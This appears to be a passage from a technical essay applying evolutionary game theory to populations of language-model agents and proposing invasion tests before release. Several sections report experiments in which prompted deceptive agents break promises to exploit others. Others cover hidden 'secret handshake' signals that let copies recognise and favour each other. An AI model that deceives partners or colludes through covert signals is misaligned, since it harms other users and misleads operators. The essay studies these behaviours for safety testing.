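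If a game has a 25% chance of ending after each round, it lasts four rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players can expect 12 points each, while a defector that meets tit-for-tat can expect 5 + 3 = 8. If the chance is 75%, tit-for-tat players can expect only 4 points and the defector 5.33, so defection can invade. In the tournament with the 25% chance and the more advanced models, the population did not change over five phases of selection. With the 75% chance, Gemini, which cooperated in 2.2% of its moves, grew from two agents to 16, while OpenAI's model, which cooperated in 95.7%, died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the exact numbers mean little, but the direction of the results is what we would expect from the payoffs.

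Retaliation also weakens when partners keep changing. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas and told them to maximise their own points. In games played once, the average score was 0.07, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. It fell to 0.02 when they used the replicator equation to simulate users moving to the models that earned more. When the same agents met repeatedly and could retaliate, the average was 0.59, and the same selection raised it to 0.99.

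When agents met new partners every round and could look up each partner's recent moves, the average was 0.32. It fell to 0.23 when the record also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a good enough record can in principle sustain cooperation as effectively as repeated play can, so the models failed because of how they used the information. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

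An early study with changing partners had somewhat better results. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave 12 agents some resources and let them donate to partners they would never meet again. Recipients got twice what was donated. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. Over ten generations, cooperation rose substantially in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while average resources declined in all five with GPT-4o.

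In the three Claude runs that succeeded, the first generation donated an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources. In the two that failed, it donated 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population will fail if its initial generosity is below some threshold, which would resemble an invasion barrier. However, with only five runs, the three most generous starts would be the three successes one time in ten even if starting generosity made no difference. Pilgrim and colleagues noted that the way each model tends to rewrite strategies may also explain part of the change.

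The stability of cooperation also depends on which agents interact. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* followed 50 GPT-4o agents on various networks for 100 generations. It reports that cooperation persisted on every network but fluctuated sharply when every agent was linked to every other.

### Groups of four and groups of 64

Many AI agents will affect each other without interacting one to one. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of assistants that share an online service with limited capacity. Each can send as many requests as it likes, but if too many assistants do so, the service slows down for everybody. The assistants don't know who the others are and cannot negotiate.

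The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write 9,216 strategies for three games. Half came from prompts that asked for a "collective" attitude, with words such as "altruistic", and half from prompts that asked for a "selfish" one. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and each agent learned only how many of the others had cooperated in the previous round.

- **Public goods:** Each agent has one point per round and can keep it or contribute it. Contributions double, and everyone gets an equal share.
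- **Collective risk:** If at least half the group contributes, everyone gets 2 points. Those who don't contribute also keep their own point.
- **Common pool:** Agents take a little or a lot from a resource that grows back, unless they take too much.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that combined one of the three models with one of the two attitudes. The assistants played in random groups, after which each user compared results with one other user and copied that user's model and attitude with a probability that rose with the difference in payoff. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is the total payoff on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best possible (100%).

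| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The large groups failed in all three games. In the public goods game, 4% means that users earned about 1.04 points per round when they could have earned 2. The 23% in the collective risk game is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 scores if nobody ever contributes. That score is above zero because the worst possible result is for contributors to fall just one short of the target.

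The public goods game shows why group size matters. If everyone contributes, everyone gets 2 points. A lone free-rider in a group of four keeps its own point and gets 3 × 2/4 = 1.5 from the others' contributions, for a total of 2.5. In a group of 64, it gets 1 + 63 × 2/64, or about 2.97. The free-rider is also harder to notice in the larger group, because each of the others loses only about 0.03 points, compared with 0.5 in the group of four.

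That cannot be the whole explanation, since free-riding pays in a single round of either game. The agents play 20 rounds, though, and can respond. Suppose the residents contribute in the first round and afterwards only if everybody contributed the round before. One free-rider in a group is then enough to end all contributions from the second round on. If free-riders make up a share ε of the population and groups of n form at random, a contributor's lead over a free-rider across the whole game is

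19(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ − (1 − 2/n).

The first term is the 19 points that a contributor gains when its group contains no free-riders, and the second is what it loses by contributing in the first round. The lead stays positive until free-riders exceed 70% of the population in groups of four, but turns negative at 4.6% in groups of 64. The residents retaliate equally fast in both cases, but a group of 64 is far more likely to contain at least one free-rider, which triggers retaliation that hurts everyone in the group.

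A more lenient policy avoids this collapse but is easier to invade. The strategy closest to the average of Claude's collective set always contributes if at least half of the other agents contributed in the previous round. A lone free-rider never brings the share below half, even in a group of four, so it earns 2.5 or 2.97 in every round and spreads. In a large group, it seems that a policy for this game must either let the first free-rider spread or let cooperation collapse once there are a few.

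Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. Some groups of four happen to consist entirely of collective agents, and these groups do very well. This can explain the results only if strategies also respond to each other. Otherwise, if each agent either always contributes or never does, a free-rider in a random group of four averages 0.5 points per round more than a contributor, no matter how many groups happen to be all contributors. The results also hardly changed when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out luck.

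Selfish policies are also not always exploitative. In the common pool game with groups of four, stronger selection raised the share of selfish users to nearly 90%, but welfare also rose, from 91% to 94%. Most of those users had Gemini's selfish strategies, which in small groups took little enough for the resource to recover. A test that classified invaders by the wording of their prompts would have wrongly labelled these strategies exploitative.

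The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the effort of switching, which would slow a takeover by selfish assistants. The strategies also came from small, cheap models with little time to reason. But the collapse in large groups does not depend on very strong selection. Welfare in the large public goods groups was still only 19% when selection was a quarter of its original strength.

Zúñiga Bolívar noted that this collapse seems to conflict with the cooperative outcomes among 12 agents, and wondered whether the copying rule or population size explained the difference. The number of players in each game seems a more likely reason. Those 12 agents always played in pairs, so a cooperative agent could punish an aggressive one without hurting anyone else.

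### One deceiver among three cleaners

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* allows a more direct comparison because it tested the same kinds of agent in both a two-player game and a group game. The agents all ran on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, but their prompts described them differently. Benevolent agents were told to care about their partner's payoff as much as their own. Deceptive agents were told to put their own payoff first and that they may mislead their partner. Neutral agents were given no such instructions.

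In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each pairing played 15 games of 30 rounds, with a 10% chance that any move would flip. The average payoffs per round form an invasion table:

| Residents | Residents earn | A rare neutral agent earns | A rare benevolent agent earns | A rare deceptive agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | – | 2.34 | 1.69 |
| Benevolent | 1.90 | 1.84 | – | 1.63 |
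| Deceptive | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.68 | – |

A deceiver earns 0.27 less per round than benevolent residents and 0.64 less than neutral ones, so it can't invade either population. Both of the other types could invade a population of deceivers, because they earn more against deceivers than deceivers earn against each other.

The benevolent agents did surprisingly badly together. Their prompt also told them to defend their score against exploitation, and they tended to retaliate harshly, so an accidental defection could greatly reduce their payoffs. According to the table, they can still invade a neutral population, because they earn 2.34 there and the residents earn 2.33, but 15 games per pairing are far too few to establish a difference of 0.01. If the benevolent agents took over, the average payoff would fall to 1.90.

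Messages helped the honest agents. When neutral agents could send each other one sentence each round, their chance of returning to cooperation after both had defected rose from 9% to 22%. Deceivers broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners stopped cooperating with them. To see how much the outcome depended on luck, the researchers resampled their games 2,000 times. A population of deceivers was stable in 26% of the samples without messages, but selection drove deceivers out when agents could send them.

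The group game had the opposite outcome. Four agents share an orchard, and in each round every agent either harvests apples or cleans up pollution. The harvesters split the apples, and the cleaners get nothing that round. Pollution rises in any round with fewer than two cleaners, and too much pollution destroys the harvest.

| Group | Messages allowed | The deceiver earns | Each of the others earns |
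|---|---|---|---|
| One deceiver, three benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| One deceiver, three benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| One deceiver, three neutral | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 |
| One deceiver, three neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 |

Messages made the exploitation much worse. Deceivers had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The other agents cleaned more often when messages were possible, in 71% to 78% of rounds instead of about 62%, which raised the total payoff. With three benevolent agents and one deceiver, the total rose from 10.18 to 11.27, but the deceiver gained more than the entire increase, so the benevolent agents ended up with less. An operator who monitored only the total harvest would have thought that messages were helping.

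These figures compare the deceiver with the agents it exploited. Invasion fitness instead compares the deceiver with benevolent agents in a group of their own, whose earnings the table of results omits. Deceivers can almost certainly invade anyway, because four benevolent agents would need a total of 28.5 per round to average 7.13 each, and no group in the table earned more than 11.5. It is less clear whether deceivers would take over completely, because that depends on what four deceivers earn together, which the table also omits.

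An honest agent can punish a deceiver without hurting others in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the orchard. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that stops cooperating with a defector cuts the defector's payoff from 5 to 1 and raises its own from 0 to 1. In the orchard, an agent that stops cleaning lets pollution rise for everyone, including the others who clean, and it cannot keep the deceiver away from the apples. Agents in the public goods game also cannot target a free-rider alone, and withholding a contribution in a group of 64 lowers the free-rider's payoff by about 0.03 points.

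Groups are not always defenceless. Tewolde and colleagues studied four dilemmas, including a repeated public goods game for three players. Cooperation after selection averaged 0.99 across the four and could not exceed 1 in any of them, so it must have been at least about 0.97 in this game. Three capable agents that can see each other's moves seem able to make a credible threat to stop contributing. Part of the failure in the orchard may therefore come from Gemma's tendency to keep cleaning for an agent that plainly did not clean.

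Changing the rules can also give a group a way to single out free-riders. Tewolde and colleagues let agents sign contracts under which they paid each other depending on what they did. With contracts, average cooperation rose from 0.80 before selection to 1.00 after it. Agents that can read each other's code might be able to refuse to cooperate with a free-rider before it exploits them. Good results in two-player games are weak evidence that a cooperative policy will last where agents can do neither, as with thousands of anonymous assistants on one overloaded service.

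## Does it matter that AI policies come in many identical copies?

The ESS conditions assume an invader that starts with a few individuals and meets almost nobody but residents. Unlike a mutant animal, an AI policy often doesn't fit that description, because a vendor can install it for millions of users in a day, and because its copies may deal with each other more often than they would by chance.

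### Releases that start above the barrier

In the ten-round donation game, tit-for-tat can spread through a population of defectors only once its share passes about 5.6%. Firms that adopt it one at a time therefore fail to establish it. When tit-for-tat agents make up 1% of the population, they average −0.79 per game and defectors average 0.03. But if a vendor switches 10% of all agents to tit-for-tat overnight, those agents average 1.10 and defectors 0.30, and owners who copy whichever policy earns more will switch the remaining agents too.

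Harmful policies can also start with many copies. In the public goods game with groups of 64, residents who contribute until somebody stops do better than free-riders only until free-riders exceed 4.6% of the population. A handful of free-riding assistants would die out, but if a vendor with 5% of the market released an update that made its assistants stop contributing, free-riders would pass that threshold and spread.

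The size of the barrier therefore matters more for AI policies than for animals. A developer would want to compare it with the largest share of agents any one vendor could change at once.

### Copies that meet each other

Assortment is the tendency of like policies to meet each other more often than chance would bring about. Let r measure the excess, and let x be the share of cooperators in a one-shot donation game. A cooperator's partner is another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, while a defector's partner is a cooperator with probability (1 − r)x. The difference is r. Since a cooperating partner is worth b and cooperating costs c, a cooperator's lead over a defector is

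rb − c.

Cooperators can invade when rb exceeds c, a condition biologists call Hamilton's rule. With b = 3 and c = 1, r has to exceed 1/3. The average payoff to cooperators is 0.2 higher than the payoff to defectors at r = 0.4, and 0.1 lower at r = 0.3. This difference doesn't depend on x, so cooperators that can invade can also take over.

Cooperation needs far less assortment in repeated games. A rare tit-for-tat agent among defectors earns 20 against another tit-for-tat agent and −1 against a defector, for an average of 21r − 1. It can therefore invade once r exceeds 1/21, about 4.8%.

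A large market share does not by itself create assortment. If 60% of agents are cooperators and everyone meets at random, cooperators and defectors both meet cooperators 60% of the time, so cooperators earn 0.8 and defectors earn 1.8. Assortment requires non-random meetings, as in a firm whose agents all come from one vendor and mostly deal with each other. If most buyers in a market used one vendor's agents and most sellers used another's, agents would meet their own copies less often than by chance. Then r would be negative, and cooperators would do even worse than under random meeting.

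Two copies of a model may follow different policies, because their owners may give them different instructions. Even a remark about the partner can change what a model does. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a repeated public goods game and told them they were playing against either "another AI agent" or themselves. The wording significantly changed how much they cooperated.

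Acting alike is also a drawback when agents need to spread out. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. Groups left more capacity unused when all members received the same random number than when members received different ones.

### Secret handshakes and mimics

Agents that can recognise their own kind don't need to meet each other often. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, imagined a mutant that gives a costless signal and checks whether its partner gives it too. For AI agents, the signal could be an odd phrase in a greeting. In the one-shot donation game, the mutant cooperates with partners that signal and defects against the rest.

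Against defectors, this "secret handshake" policy earns 0, the same as defectors earn against each other, but two handshakers that meet earn 2 each. The equilibrium condition holds only as a tie and the stability condition fails, so handshakers invade. They spread slowly at first because their average payoff exceeds the defectors' by only twice the handshakers' share of the population. By the replicator equation, handshakers that start at 1% of the population need about 51 units of time to reach half. If a vendor releases them to 10% of users, they need about 5 units.

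Cooperation built this way doesn't last in the one-shot game. A mimic that gives the signal and then defects earns 3 from a handshaker, while handshakers earn only 2 from each other, so mimics spread until everyone signals and defects. A mutant with a new signal can then start the process again. Robson concludes that the better outcome can be reached "temporarily but not permanently".

In a repeated game, handshakers can follow the signal with tit-for-tat. Over ten rounds, a mimic then gains 3 once, while handshakers earn 20 from each other. Robson thought this made the evolution of cooperation "ultimately inevitable", but a later theorem by García and van Veelen shows that populations can stop cooperating again. In *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma* (2001), players send the signal before every round, and sending it lowers their payoff. They then cooperate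 for a positive fraction of the time, even as mutations become extremely rare. A higher reward for defecting against a cooperator sometimes increases cooperation.

Handshakes can also evolve without anyone designing them. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, pitted 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other in pairs, in populations of up to 14. They had trained three of the strategies to take over a population after starting as half of it. Two of the three evolved a handshake. One of them cooperates twice, defects once, and then keeps cooperating only with partners that made the same three moves.

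These handshakers do much better when many copies are released at once than when a single copy is. In a population of 14, one of them ranked 30th as a lone invader but first when it started with half the places. The best lone invaders mostly cooperated until their partner defected, because an invader surrounded by strangers has to get its points from playing with them. Once established, handshakers were very hard to displace. The best resident, a human-designed strategy with a handshake, survived a lone invader 99.8% of the time on average, while a resident facing a neutral invader survives 92.9% of the time.

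This is bad for users of other agents because that strategy cooperates almost only with itself. The populations were tiny, though, and Knight and colleagues expect that mistakes could make handshakes brittle.

### Programs that read each other's code

A mimic succeeds because others can't tell from a signal what the agent will do next. Software can provide better evidence, since one program can read another's code before acting. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered players who submit programs instead of moves. His example program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 2 in the donation game. It defects against any other program, which therefore earns at most 0, even though the game is played only once.

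This program, which later researchers named CliqueBot, is therefore an ESS against every possible program. No such policy exists for ordinary repeated games, because every resident policy has a variant that differs only in an instruction that is never used. CliqueBot can distinguish such a variant from itself because their program texts differ.

The same strictness makes CliqueBot impractical. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that CliqueBot will defect against a copy of itself if someone has added so much as a comment to the copy's code. If a vendor updates half of its agents, each version defects against the other, and average earnings drop from 2 to 1. If owners copy the higher earner, the new version will spread only if it starts with more than half of the population, so an update that starts with a small share would die out.

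In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compared a world of such programs to "all-out war between incompatible cliques". Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation depends on the other's, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both cooperate. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of P, so the system can prove that P is true if it is provable, and can therefore prove P. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if different programmers wrote them.

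FairBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, so they can drift into its population as neutral invaders. PrudentBot, from the same paper, prevents this by also requiring a proof that its partner would defect against a defector before it cooperates. The table shows what a rare invader earns against four kinds of resident in the one-shot donation game. In each case, residents earn 2 from each other.

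| Resident | Mimic | Unconditional cooperator | Harmlessly edited copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshaker | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| CliqueBot | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| FairBot | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Only CliqueBot excludes all three. A policy that tolerates harmless edits has neutral invaders by definition, so a vendor that wants to update its agents gradually has to accept some drift.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied populations of such programs with the replicator equation and these payoffs. Their eight programs included unconditional cooperators and defectors, several that simulate their partner, and a FairBot that gives up if it finds no proof below a set length. Every population they simulated ended in full cooperation, usually with FairBots surviving alongside unconditional cooperators and a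 version of tit-for-tat. These results assume one answer to an open question about proof length, which determines the outcome of two of the pairings. Under the other answer, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation.

The shares of the surviving policies can drift without harm as long as enough FairBots remain. FairBot made up at least one ninth of the population in every fully cooperative equilibrium. When its share is exactly one ninth, unconditional cooperators make up two thirds and the version of tit-for-tat two ninths, and an exploiter can invade if FairBot's share falls any further.

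Duclaux and colleagues then restricted how much the programs could find out about each other. They measured transparency as the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its partner's identity that its information removes. When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure that their partner was suitable, every population defected at a transparency of 0.47 and every one cooperated at 0.48. The threshold was lower for programs that required less confidence, and programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

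They also prove a general version of the mimic's argument. If a player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its partner but acts differently, players gain nothing by reading each other's code, and the prisoner's dilemma ends in mutual defection as usual.

Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate, but they won't necessarily do so. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure against hostile opponents, including the payoffs from mutual defection. His general construction also covers groups. In the public goods game with 64 players, the others would read the free-rider's program before contributing and would withhold, leaving it with 1 point instead of 2.97. But a single program that differed from the rest would also end cooperation among the other 63.

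Nobody can yet prove such theorems about a large language model from its weights, so simulation may be more practical. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its partner and responds to the result. If that probability is 5%, a chain of simulations between two such programs takes about 20 runs on average to end. A defector gets cooperation 5% of the time and earns 0.15 on average, far below the residents' 2. Simulation is easier for an agent that deals with copies of itself, because it already has the program it needs to run.

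### Language models as readers of code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can use each other's code in practice. They first showed models 239 published strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with random strings.

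An accuracy of 88% would be enough to keep out simple defectors. Suppose an agent in the one-shot donation game cooperates when it judges its partner to be a cooperator, and judges correctly with probability q. Residents earn 2q from each other and a defector earns 3(1 − q), so residents earn more if q exceeds 60%. At 88% they earn 1.76 and the defector 0.36. However, the people who wrote those 239 strategies were not trying to fool a language model, and an invader needs only one defecting program that residents reliably mistake for a cooperator.

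In the main experiment, Kimi-K2 agents wrote a new Python program in each of ten stages, after seeing their opponent's previous one. The programs could read each other's code during play. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into the replicator equation.

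In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable. The starting shares determine which one a population reaches, so releasing many copies of one type could change the outcome. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid, and each loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of their colour. Plain payoff maximisers took over this game from every starting mixture. This eliminated the cooperative agents, even though all three types generally earned most when paired with them.

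The programs inspected each other's code most in the first stage. They did so much less afterwards, as the agents adapted their next program to what they had seen. The Coin Game result therefore doesn't show that cooperation fails when agents make full use of transparency. The program-writing experiment also used only one model and two-player games, and instructions to the programmer spread through its population rather than particular programs.

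### One agent for everybody

If a single agent acts for both players in the donation game, it can choose mutual cooperation, with no rival policy to exploit it. Paliskara and colleagues compared this arrangement, which they call a coordinator, with teams in which each user has a separate agent running on the same model. Besides the shared token budget, they tested a queue for merging software fixes before a release and a fully booked clinic that has to fit in urgent patients.

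| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The third gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time and whose displaced patient the clinic also rebooked. All these teams could exchange messages. In a fourth setting, which involved shared meal orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

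The agents ran the same model but didn't act as one, and exploitation explains little of that failure. As teams sharing the token budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the meal-order and booking tasks, users' agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived. An invasion test designed only to detect exploiters would miss these failures.

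Teams don't always need a coordinator to do well. Adding three instructions, such as to finish the booking before ending the call, raised Opus 5's clinic teams from 71% to 95%, higher than with a coordinator. In reruns of failed orders and bookings, 73% of Opus 5's cases succeeded when checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. A team lead also helped with the token budget, though Paliskara and colleagues note that systems that arise on their own may not have a lead.

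Their experiments don't test whether a coordinator would keep its users. Suppose it cooperates for everybody in the donation game, and one user switches to a private agent that defects. If the coordinator keeps cooperating with that agent, the user's earnings rise from 2 to 3, and others have a reason to follow. A coordinator that serves most but not all of a market therefore still needs a policy towards outsiders that can resist invasion. Serving everyone through one agent would remove that problem, but any flaw in the agent would then affect every user.

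## How would a policy be tested for resistance to invasion before release?

Two research groups have proposed something close to an invasion test. Willis and colleagues offer a "pre-deployment test for model developers", in which a model's cooperative and selfish strategies play together in groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256. For every possible mix of the two, they run 200 games with newly drawn strategies and record the group's welfare. They write that welfare should at least be good when cooperative strategies are in the majority, and ideally should fall only gradually as the selfish share grows. In the public goods game, Gemini's strategies did well even in entirely selfish groups, while welfare among Claude's and GPT's strategies collapsed once the cooperative share fell to about 40%.

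*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* calls resilience to invaders a benchmark for multi-agent safety. Its group game comes closer to the situation the ESS conditions describe, because it places one agent with one persona among three agents with another, for all six combinations of its three personas.

Neither proposal sets a pass mark. The welfare test measures how much harm selfish strategies do at a given share of the group, but it doesn't test resistance because it doesn't show whether that share would grow. A developer has to measure invasion fitness to find that out.

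### Choosing the setting and the resident

Suppose a vendor is about to release a purchasing agent that will negotiate with other firms' agents. The vendor has to decide how many agents play each test game, how often the same ones meet again, whether they can exchange messages, and how often a move goes wrong. Each of these affected the outcome in at least some of the experiments with language models, so the test games should match the market as closely as possible.

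The vendor also needs a stand-in for fitness, which should be whatever owners use to decide which agent to copy. If they compare savings per purchase, an agent that saves money by breaking agreements has high fitness, even if its partners complain. The resident has to be an exact configuration, including the model version, system prompt, memory and tools, because changing any of them could change the policy.

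A new agent won't necessarily become the resident, though. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a maker of self-driving cars that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. Their share could change from one day to the next, for example if a competitor recalls its cars.

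In DeepMind's Melting Pot test suite, researchers train a population of agents in a small game world, such as one where players harvest berries and clean a river, and then mix it with agents it has never met. The agents under test are the majority in "resident mode" and the minority in "visitor mode". A third test fills every place with copies of a single policy to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 worlds and 250 test scenarios.

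Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward were often less robust to unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own reward. So when copies of a vendor's agent cooperate well with each other, that is weak evidence that they will cope with outsiders.

Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the unfamiliar agents. In resident mode, that score measures how well the residents cope, but an invader that harms them only slightly could still earn more than they do and spread. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also recording the unfamiliar agents' reward, to detect side effects on others. Resident mode can then serve as an invasion test. With one unfamiliar agent, its reward is c in the payoff table for residents and invaders, and the test with identical copies gives a.

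### Gathering invaders

The vendor could start by testing the resident policy against published strategies and models it prompts to exploit their partners. These tests don't show what a determined competitor could achieve, so the vendor should also search directly for an invader with positive invasion fitness by freezing the resident and training an agent to earn as much as possible from it.

In empirical game-theoretic analysis, which Wellman and colleagues survey, researchers have long used the payoff table from one round of simulations to decide which policies to add, then repeated the process with the larger table. In one study of trading strategies, for example, researchers found a new strategy by genetic search, varying candidates over many rounds and selecting those that did best against the equilibrium of an existing table. For a release test, the vendor would train a new invader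 after each change to the resident, until it no longer found one that could spread.

An agent trained against the resident is good at raising c, but training could easily miss policies that only tie with the resident or that succeed by helping each other. The vendor should therefore add such policies to the test deliberately, such as a copy of the resident that no longer retaliates and an agent with a secret handshake. The test should also include ordinary agents that use few tokens, because the market that charged arithmetic agents for tokens produced useless agents that nobody had designed.

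In a cooperative population, a tester cannot detect a copy that no longer retaliates from payoffs alone, but Willis and colleagues describe a way to detect one. They run each strategy through all 5,461 possible histories of a seven-round game with three opponents and record how often it cooperates after each one. Two strategies with equal payoffs can differ greatly in this "behavioural fingerprint". A 20-round game has about 367 billion histories, so a tester would have to sample them and include many in which a partner has just defected.

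Large groups make a complete payoff table impractical. With ten policies and groups of 64, there are about 97 billion possible group compositions. But checking one resident policy against nine rare invaders requires only ten of these compositions: one with 64 residents, and nine in which a single invader replaces one resident. Estimating an invasion barrier requires more, because invaders are then common enough to meet each other. Wellman and colleagues describe approximations in which one simulated player stands for many. One study they describe used four or six players to represent financial markets of up to 216 agents.

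### How many games are enough?

Payoffs vary from game to game, so the vendor has to play enough games to separate a real difference from luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of games needed for each pairing is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/δ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the payoff between games.

In the two-player experiment with personas, a deceptive agent among benevolent residents earned 0.27 less per round than they earned from each other. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5, an assumption made for illustration, detecting that gap takes about 54 games per pairing. A benevolent agent among neutral residents earned 0.01 more than they did, and detecting that gap takes about 39,000 games. At 30 rounds per game, that is more than two million language model decisions per pairing.

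The experiment used 15 games per pairing. Under the same assumption, that is enough to detect a gap of about 0.51, but it would detect a gap of 0.27 only about three times in ten.

Even a small payoff lead can let an invader take over the population if it has enough time. Under the replicator equation, an invader with a constant lead of 0.01 grows from 1% of the population to half in about 460 units of time, compared with 17 units for a lead of 0.27. The smallest lead worth detecting therefore depends on how long the vendor expects the policy to stay in use.

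In the auctions that Wellman and colleagues use as an example, each bidder offers a fixed fraction of what the next item is worth to it. If all three bidders offer 50%, they earn 36.8 each, but a bidder that switches to 30% earns 36.9. That difference of 0.1 is the only reason the 50% policy is not an equilibrium in their table. Even 10,000 independent games per pairing would establish that difference only if payoffs had a standard deviation below about 3.6, which seems unlikely because the average payoffs in the table range from 22 to 51.5.

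Testing many invaders further raises the number of games needed per pairing. If a hundred invaders all did exactly as well as the resident, about five would still appear different in tests at the 5% level. Dividing the significance level by the number of invaders corrects for this, but detecting a gap of 0.27 then takes about 130 games per pairing instead of 54.

The vendor should also pass a policy only if the whole confidence interval for the invader's fitness lies below zero. If the lack of a significant difference counted as a pass, a test with very few games would approve almost anything. With 54 games and a measured gap of 0.27, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to −0.08, so the resident passes.

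### Barriers and rankings

The other two payoffs, b and d, determine the invasion barrier, which is often much less certain than the payoffs. For example, the 78% barrier for ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies came from leads of 0.91 and 0.26. If each lead could be off by 0.19 either way, the barrier could be anywhere from 62% to 94%. A cautious vendor would compare the lower figure with the largest share of agents that a competitor could switch at once.

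In a small market, the vendor would also estimate each invader's fixation probability. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, developed a method that turns such probabilities into a ranking of agents. Like most such models, theirs assumes that one invader wins or dies out before the next arrives. If the newcomer's lead Δ is the same at every share, the formula for fixation probability simplifies to

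ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

where m is the size of the population and α is the intensity of selection. These probabilities define a Markov chain whose states are the policies, and α-Rank scores each policy by the share of time that the population spends using it.

In rock-paper-scissors, where the moves beat one another in a cycle, α-Rank gives each move a score of one third. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a free implementation of α-Rank, notes that the Elo ratings used in chess can't represent such a cycle. α-Rank has also ranked 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at different points in its training. A version saved 86.4% of the way through came fifth, ahead of several that had trained for longer. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025).

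The choice of α-Rank version matters when testing for exploitation. In the single-population version, Omidshafiei and colleagues set each of two policies' fitness to what it earns against the other. Δ is then c − b, the invader's lead over its partner, but it should be c − a. The difference doesn't matter in chess, where a policy that usually beats the resident can also invade.

In the donation game, leaving out what tit-for-tat players earn from each other can reverse the result. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a defector earns 3 and tit-for-tat earns −1. With 100 agents, α = 1 and payoffs averaged per round, the α-Rank formula gives a lone defector a 33% chance of taking over. The fixation formula that includes the omitted payoffs gives it less than one chance in 10³⁴. The version of α-Rank with a separate population for each player avoids the problem, because the newcomer and the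 policy it might replace both face the same residents.

### Several invaders at once

α-Rank never has more than two policies competing in the same population, so it can't reveal invaders that succeed together. A construction from a proof in Etessami and Lochbihler's *The Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* shows how hard these can be to find. Suppose residents earn 1 from each other and 3/4 from each of a hundred rival policies. Each rival earns 1 from residents and from any other rival it is compatible with, but nothing from incompatible rivals or its own copies.

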